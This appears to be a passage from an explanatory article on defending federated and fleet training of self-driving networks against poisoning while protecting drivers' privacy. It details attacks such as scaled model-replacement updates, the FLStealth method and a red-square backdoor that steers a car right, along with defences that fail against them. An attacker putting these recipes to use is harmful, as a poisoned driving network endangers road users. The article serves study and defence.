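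These proofs do not stop someone from hiding the wrong thing, so a dishonest employee could blur a stop sign and still produce a valid proof. They also don't show which clips belong together. The signature would identify the car to the partner unless the proof hides the car's public key or the car uses a group signature. The edited photos in the experiments did not come from a fleet, and the method is not known to have been used to train driving networks.

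### The designs compared

For a carmaker that already receives the VIN with every clip, weekly pseudonyms with an outside trustee look like the best compromise. They allow a full recall, need no new hardware in the car, and keep an honest driver's clips mostly separate. Direct anonymous attestation is better for drivers who don't trust the carmaker to delete anything, but the carmaker loses most of its ability to recall older clips. The table assumes the server also checks each car's credentials.

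| Design | Who can link a car's uploads | Limits Sybil attacks | Recall of older clips | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Carmaker | Yes | All | Drivers' privacy | Tesla's safety-event clips |
| Weekly pseudonym with trustee | Carmaker within a week; trustee beyond it | Yes | All, while the trustee keeps the key | An independent trustee | None known for fleet training |
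| Certificates with linkage values | Carmaker within a week; authorities together beyond it | Yes, with one certificate a week | As far back as the authorities keep seeds | Several organisations | Messages between cars |
| Group signatures | Opener | Keeps out fake cars, but one car can pose as many | Yes, best with traceable signatures | A trusted opener | None known for fleet training |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Carmaker within a week | Yes, one pseudonym per chip | Same week only, unless the secret becomes known | Suitable chips in every car | Computer security chips |
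| Rate-limited credentials | Nobody, below the limit | Yes, by capping uploads | None | Lost clips from busy honest drivers | Apple devices |
| Proofs for edited images | Depends on the signature | No | Depends on the signature | Hours of computation per clip | Experiments on photos |
| Deletion of the VIN | Nobody by identifier | Only on arrival | None by car | Lost traceability | BMW's training clips |

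## Training on the device and sharing only model updates

A carmaker could leave the clips in the cars instead of hiding which ones came from the same car. In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends the server only the resulting changes to the parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) mentions Toyota and Ford among the companies exploring the method. The BMW, Volkswagen and Tesla programmes described earlier all upload recordings.

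Federated learning removes most of the defences that work on clips, because the carmaker has no archive in which to look for a dummy cyclist, compare signs with a map or delete what one car sent. Attackers can still stage scenes for passing cars, which train on what they record. Attackers with an altered car have an easier job, since they no longer need a believable clip and can send the server any model update they like.

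### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks M vehicles and sends them the current parameters θ. Vehicle k trains on its own recordings for a few passes, ends up with slightly different parameters, and returns the difference Δ_k. The server then averages the updates:

θ ← θ + Σ q_k · Δ_k

The weights q_k add up to 1. They are usually proportional to the number of samples each vehicle trained on, but a malicious vehicle can overstate that number to gain more weight. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) therefore gives every vehicle the same weight, 1/M.

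Equal weights do not stop a vehicle from sending an oversized update. Suppose that ten vehicles take part and that nine honest ones each want to raise a certain parameter by 1. The attacker wants it to fall by 5. The ten updates must then add up to −50, so the attacker sends −59. For all the parameters together, the attacker's update is

Δ_a = M · (θ_target − θ) − Σ Δ_honest

where θ_target is the network the attacker wants everyone to have. *CARVY-FL* (2026) calls this model replacement and treats its combination with a backdoor as the main threat to federated learning. The attacker rarely knows the honest updates, but late in training they are small and can be ignored.

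Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, tested scaled updates on a network that classifies traffic lights. Five of 20 vehicles added a backdoor pattern to their training images and scaled up their updates. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 99.74 to 51.30 per cent. Two other averaging rules in the study, FoolsGold and CONTRA, both scored 51.20 per cent even without an attack, presumably the score for always choosing the most common colour. The attack therefore seems to have left the network unable to classify the lights, which any test would reveal. An attacker who wanted to hide the backdoor would scale the updates more carefully.

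### Averages that ignore outliers

A robust averaging rule, such as the trimmed mean, limits the effect of unusual updates. For each parameter, the trimmed mean sorts the values from all the vehicles, drops the b highest and the b lowest, and averages the rest. In the example with ten vehicles and b = 1, it drops the −59 and one honest value, and the parameter rises by 1 as it should.

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each one the score

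s_k = Σ ‖Δ_k − Δ_j‖²

where the sum runs over the M − f − 2 updates closest to update k, and f is the number of attackers the server expects. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. An attacker far from everyone else gets a high score, but the network also learns from only one vehicle per round. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several of the best-scoring updates.

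In Mia and Amini's test, the trimmed mean kept 99.44 per cent accuracy against the scaled updates, and Krum kept 98.64 per cent. An attack designed against Krum reduced its accuracy to 84.31 per cent. The study reports no attack success rate for the backdoor, so it is unknown whether the networks that remained accurate still contained the backdoor.

### Four malicious vehicles out of forty

Garg and colleagues tested these rules on a harder task, predicting a car's path from one camera image. The network outputs the path as 17 points in space, spaced more closely near the car. The correct answers are the car's later positions, taken from satellite navigation and motion sensors, so no one has to label the images. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which test vehicles recorded in 14 European countries over two years.

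The simulated fleet had 40 vehicles, four of them malicious. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten vehicles at random. Every vehicle had 60 new images each round, as if it had discarded the old ones to save storage. A round includes one attacker on average, and about 70 per cent of rounds include at least one.

Their untargeted attack, FLStealth, makes the network worse at everything while sending updates that look ordinary. The malicious vehicle first trains an honest model θ_H on its images. It then trains a harmful model θ_B to minimise

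−κ · ℓ(θ_B) + MSE(θ_H, θ_B)

Here ℓ is the prediction error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the parameters of the two models. The minus sign rewards errors, while the MSE term keeps the harmful model close to the honest one. A smaller κ makes the update less harmful and harder to notice. The researchers set κ to 10⁻⁹.

The off-track attack is meant to make the car turn right when a red square appears in the image. The malicious vehicles added a square one tenth of the image's height at a random position in 30 per cent of their images and bent the last five points of the path to the right. The updates became easy to spot when the share of altered images was much larger, and the network did not learn the backdoor when it was much smaller.

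Besides Krum and the trimmed mean, the server could use a small dataset of its own. FLTrust trains on this dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the server's. Loss Defence tests each vehicle's model on the dataset and drops the four with the largest errors. LFR checks how the average changes when a vehicle is left out. LossFusion runs both Loss Defence and LFR and keeps the better result. PCA Defence reduces each update to a few numbers and then looks for outliers.

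The table gives the average prediction error, where lower is better. The last two columns show the error of the same poisoned networks on images without and with the red square.

| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Off-track, no square | Off-track, with square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 342 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million | – | – |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 | – | – |
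| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

FLStealth got past most of the rules that compare updates with one another. Loss Defence stopped it because an attack that raises the error is easy to find by measuring the error. LFR failed because, when two attackers took part, their updates could partly cancel out, so removing either one made the average worse. In those rounds LFR kept both and removed four other vehicles, which gave the attackers more weight. Garg and colleagues note that this happened rarely, so the average of 42.5 probably comes from a few very bad rounds.

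An error in the billions is easy to notice once the round is over. A carmaker that tested the network before installing it would go back to the previous version and lose some training time. The modest rise in error from 3.56 to 5.42 under Krum is perhaps more worrying, because engineers might attribute it to bad weather in that month's recordings.

The evidence on the off-track attack is mixed. The square raised the error by 0.33 without a defence and by 0.06 to 0.39 with one. Garg and colleagues call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective against the attack, but later write that it evaded every defence. Even with Multi-Krum, where the error rose least, they saw the predicted paths bend when the square appeared. The error is also averaged over 17 points, so it understates the change at the points that moved most. If only the last five moved, a rise of 0.33 means that their error grew by about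 1.1 on average.

The paper doesn't report how an unpoisoned network performs on images with the square. That network might also do slightly worse, because the square covers part of the picture. The scores also vary between sets of runs. Multi-Krum's error was 3.46 without an attack and 3.24 with one, so the ranking of the defences is uncertain. In a more realistic test, a person beside a road in Singapore held up a laptop displaying the pattern, and a network trained with LossFusion steered right. The test compared a single photograph with a copy from which the researchers had edited the person out.

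Garg and colleagues made some things easier for the defences, for example by supplying the number of attackers, which was four. They also assigned images to vehicles at random, so every honest vehicle had a similar mixture of roads and weather. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

### Honest vehicles that look like attackers

Robust averaging works best when honest updates resemble one another. Suppose 17 of 20 vehicles drive on dry roads and three drive in snow. For a parameter that helps the network recognise snow, the 17 send values near 0 and the three send 5. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values discards all the values from the vehicles in snow, which the network needed in order to learn to recognise it. The server could not distinguish these three vehicles from three attackers who sent 5.

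If the server drops fewer values to keep the snow updates, it also keeps more of what attackers send. An attacker can choose a value just inside the honest range and send it in every round. That range widens as the honest vehicles become more varied.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested this with real photographs of road surfaces. They gave 100 simulated vehicles different mixtures of road conditions and had 30 of them label water-covered roads as dry. The server picked 20 vehicles in each of 60 rounds. The table shows the results for one of the networks, DenseNet-121.

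| Averaging rule | Water recognised | Water called dry | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 78.0% | 5.2% | 86.2% |
| Plain average | 29.7% | 41.1% | 78.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 25.8% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Krum | 28.2% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| FedTrident | 74.7% | 6.4% | 85.1% |

With the trimmed mean or Krum, the model recognised water even less often than with the plain average. FedTrident did better by examining only the parameters that feed the network's outputs for particular road conditions. Relabelling water as dry changes the parameters for those two outputs most. FedTrident finds the two outputs whose parameters differ most across updates, sorts the vehicles into two groups by those parameters, and discards the denser group, since attackers with the same aim send similar updates. However, it always forms two groups and discards one, so it could discard similar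 updates from honest vehicles in one snowy valley.

FedTrident keeps a rating for each vehicle so that one bad round does not exclude it. The rating starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 after an accepted update. It falls by 0.15 after a rejected update, by 0.30 after a second in a row and by 0.45 after a third, which excludes the vehicle. An attacker with every other update rejected would last until the 15th update. A vehicle takes part about 12 times in the 60 rounds, so that attacker would usually reach the end of training without being excluded.

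The server then subtracts the excluded vehicle's past updates from the network. The result is only approximate, because the other vehicles trained on a network that already contained those updates. Both the rating and the subtraction require the server to link updates from the same vehicle, so the conflict over linking uploads arises in federated learning too. Liu and Papadimitratos use pseudonyms that can be linked within one training process but not across processes.

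### Other experiments on fleets

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found much worse failures than Mia and Amini did. Their network controls the acceleration of cars between a braking vehicle in front and another vehicle behind, in a simulator built from drone recordings of a highway in Baltimore. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for avoiding collisions. Without attackers, ten federated agents learned to avoid every avoidable collision.

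With two malicious agents, the share of scenarios without a collision fell to between 7 and 14 per cent under plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, except that the trimmed mean stayed at 100 per cent against one of three attacks. Joining the poisoned fleet was otherwise far worse than training alone, which avoided collisions in 89 per cent of scenarios.

The attackers in this experiment knew every honest agent's update and the server's averaging rule, which no car owner would know. Learning by trial and error also makes honest updates more variable. The researchers' rule, SecApp, compares updates with those of the majority and with the previous round's average. It avoided every collision when up to 40 per cent of the agents were malicious, but performance dropped sharply once attackers were in the majority. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) also identifies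 the remaining risk of such filters as their need for an honest majority. One attacker could break that majority by posing as many vehicles, unless the server checks anonymous credentials like those described in the previous section.

Several studies concern networks that detect false messages between vehicles. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), attackers relabelled malicious messages as harmless, and the more vehicles they controlled, the more often the network mistook malicious messages for harmless ones. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that poisoned labels affect vehicles several hops away even when there is no central server and vehicles average model updates directly with their neighbours.

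Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, poisoned training data without changing the labels. On each compromised vehicle, they replaced the most informative values in 10 per cent of the harmless messages with extreme ones typical of malicious messages, so the detector learned to treat such values as harmless. The attack succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, while accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed.

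The defence relabels or removes suspicious messages, which kept the attack's success low. But it runs on each vehicle before training, so an attacker who controls a vehicle's software can skip it. The server would need attestation from every vehicle to confirm that the defence had run.

Experiments with physical vehicles are rare and small. The master's thesis *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ben Chaabene, 2026) used three model cars, one of them malicious. The malicious car lowered overall accuracy by 20 per cent and recognition of the attacked class by more than 25 per cent.

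### Adding up updates without seeing them

Model updates can reveal clips that never leave the car, because the updates depend on the images used in training. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from single updates, particularly when a vehicle trained on only a few images. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which learns only their sum.

A simple version uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three vehicles have the updates 2, 5 and −1. Vehicles 1 and 2 agree on the secret number 40, vehicles 1 and 3 on 7, and vehicles 2 and 3 on 15. In each pair, the vehicle with the lower number adds the secret and the other subtracts it. The vehicles send

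2 + 40 + 7 = 49,    5 − 40 + 15 = −20,    −1 − 7 − 15 = −23

The server adds these up and gets 6, the same as 2 + 5 − 1. Real protocols use remainders after division by a large number, so that the masked values look completely random. They can also recover when a car loses its connection halfway through.

The server can no longer run the trimmed mean, Krum or FedTrident, because all three need the individual updates. In the earlier example with ten vehicles, it would receive only the total of −50 and could not determine whether one vehicle had sent −59 or all ten had sent −5. It could test the new network and reject the whole round if the network failed, but a network with a backdoor would pass that test.

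A zero-knowledge proof restores part of the check. Each vehicle proves that the length of its hidden update is below a limit C:

‖Δ_k‖ ≤ C

RoFL, a system presented by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues in 2023, combines secure aggregation with such proofs. If the limit in the example is 2, the server rejects the −59. The attacker can go no lower than −2, so the parameter rises by 0.7 instead of 1. The attacker can still do harm over many rounds, and a proof of an update's size doesn't show its direction. A vehicle that trains a backdoor into its model in the ordinary way, as in the off-track attack, may well not need an oversized update.

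Multiparty computation could also apply a robust rule to the hidden updates. Several servers each hold pieces of the updates that are meaningless on their own, and they calculate the result together. Mia and Amini measured the time and messages this required for FLTrust, which held up well in their traffic-light tests. Under this protection, fifty rounds took 14 hours with FLTrust and 4 hours with plain averaging, and FLTrust needed 14 times as many messages. They used a very small network and ran everything on one ordinary computer, so the ratios are more informative than the hours.

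### Limiting influence with random noise

Differential privacy limits how much one contributor can change the result of a calculation. At vehicle level, it requires that for every possible set S of trained networks,

P( A(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(D′) ∈ S )

A is the randomized training procedure, and D and D′ are two collections that differ only in one vehicle's data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, because an outsider who studies the network learns less about whether a particular car took part. To achieve this, the server shortens any update longer than C to length C, averages the updates, and adds enough random noise to hide any single one.

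The same inequality limits the effect of poisoning. Let S be the set of networks that mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. One malicious vehicle can multiply the probability that training produces a network in S by at most e^ε. Applying the inequality k times shows that k vehicles can multiply it by at most e^(kε). The table uses ε = 0.5 and assumes that this probability is 0.1 per cent without attackers.

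| Malicious vehicles | Largest factor | Highest probability of a bad network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 10 | 148 | 15% |
| 14 | 1,097 | No limit |

The guarantee holds however the attack works, so it also covers backdoors that nobody has thought of yet. It is strong against one or two cars but soon becomes useless as the group of attackers grows. Developers also often accept a larger ε to keep the network accurate, and at ε = 5 the factor for a single vehicle is already 148. These figures are upper limits, though, and a real attack by ten vehicles may achieve much less.

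Training usually satisfies a slightly weaker condition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. For ten vehicles at ε = 0.5, this term grows to about 227 · δ. With δ = 0.00001, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to the 15 per cent.

The limit applies equally to honest vehicles, so differential privacy keeps the network from learning much about rare situations. If only ten cars in the fleet have met a deer on a wet road, the network cannot depend much on those ten, whatever they recorded.

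A carmaker could also use this method on uploaded clips, but it would have to know which clips came from the same vehicle to limit their combined effect. If it deleted the records linking them, it could not provide the guarantee.

### Noise that helps the attacker

Drivers who do not trust the server may want the car to add the noise before sending anything. This is called local differential privacy, and it can make poisoning easier.

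Suppose 10,000 cars report whether they have seen ice on a certain road. Each gives the true answer with probability p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 0.5, p is 0.62. If y is the share of cars that report ice, the server corrects for the random answers by calculating

estimated share = ( y − (1 − p) ) / ( 2p − 1 )

If no car has seen ice, the random step still makes about 38 per cent of cars report it, and the correction brings the estimate close to zero. If 100 malicious cars, 1 per cent of the fleet, skip the random step and always report ice, the correction magnifies their answers and the estimate rises to 2.5 per cent. With the stronger privacy of ε = 0.1, it rises to 10.5 per cent.

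Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in 2021 that all protocols in which each user sends a single message have this weakness. If privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, a small fraction of malicious users can completely hide the true distribution. In the same year, Cao, Jia and Gong showed how fake users can make chosen items look common in such statistics, and they too found that stronger privacy helps the attacker.

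Privacy noise also makes model updates easier to poison. When every car adds noise to its update, the honest updates spread further apart, so a robust aggregation rule has to accept a wider range of values. An attacker can leave out the noise and use that whole range for poison.

### The price of having both

Allouah and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a system must give up if it protects data with local noise and also withstands malicious participants. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* proves the limit for a simple task, estimating an average, and the 2023 paper states it for n vehicles with m samples each, f of them malicious. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared error is at least about

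d / (ε² · n · m²)  +  (f / n) · 1 / (ε² · m²)  +  (f / n) · G²

where d is the number of parameters and G measures how much the honest vehicles differ from one another. The first term is the cost of privacy alone. The last is the cost of robustness alone, and it grows with G because attackers can hide among varied honest vehicles. The middle term appears only when a system wants both, since attackers can also hide in the noise.

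For a million parameters, 10,000 vehicles with 60 samples each, 100 attackers and ε = 0.5, the first term is 0.11 if no honest contribution is longer than 1. That may be tolerable, since an error of 1 is about as bad as ignoring the data. With 40 vehicles, as in the path-prediction experiment, the first term would be 28, and the noise would outweigh everything else. A larger fleet reduces this term but not the last one, which depends on the share of attackers rather than their number.

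The result assumes that fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious and that each honest vehicle adds its own noise because it does not trust the server. It also assumes a privacy guarantee that hides one sample, such as a single clip, not everything a vehicle recorded. Hiding all of a vehicle's data would amount to setting m to 1, which raises the first term in the example from 0.11 to 400. Allouah and colleagues also gave a training method that nearly reaches the limit, but the proof of this requires a loss function with a single minimum, which deep driving networks do not have.

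If the server is trusted, it can add noise once to the average, and the error from hiding a whole vehicle falls to roughly d / (ε² · n²), or 0.04 in the example. In 2025, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan proposed a compromise called CafCor. Each pair of participants shares a secret random seed and uses it to add noise that largely cancels out in the average, much like the masks in secure aggregation. The server still sees individual updates, hidden under that noise, so it can apply a robust rule to them. The researchers proved that CafCor's accuracy comes close to that of a trusted server, and they tested it on standard benchmarks rather than driving data.
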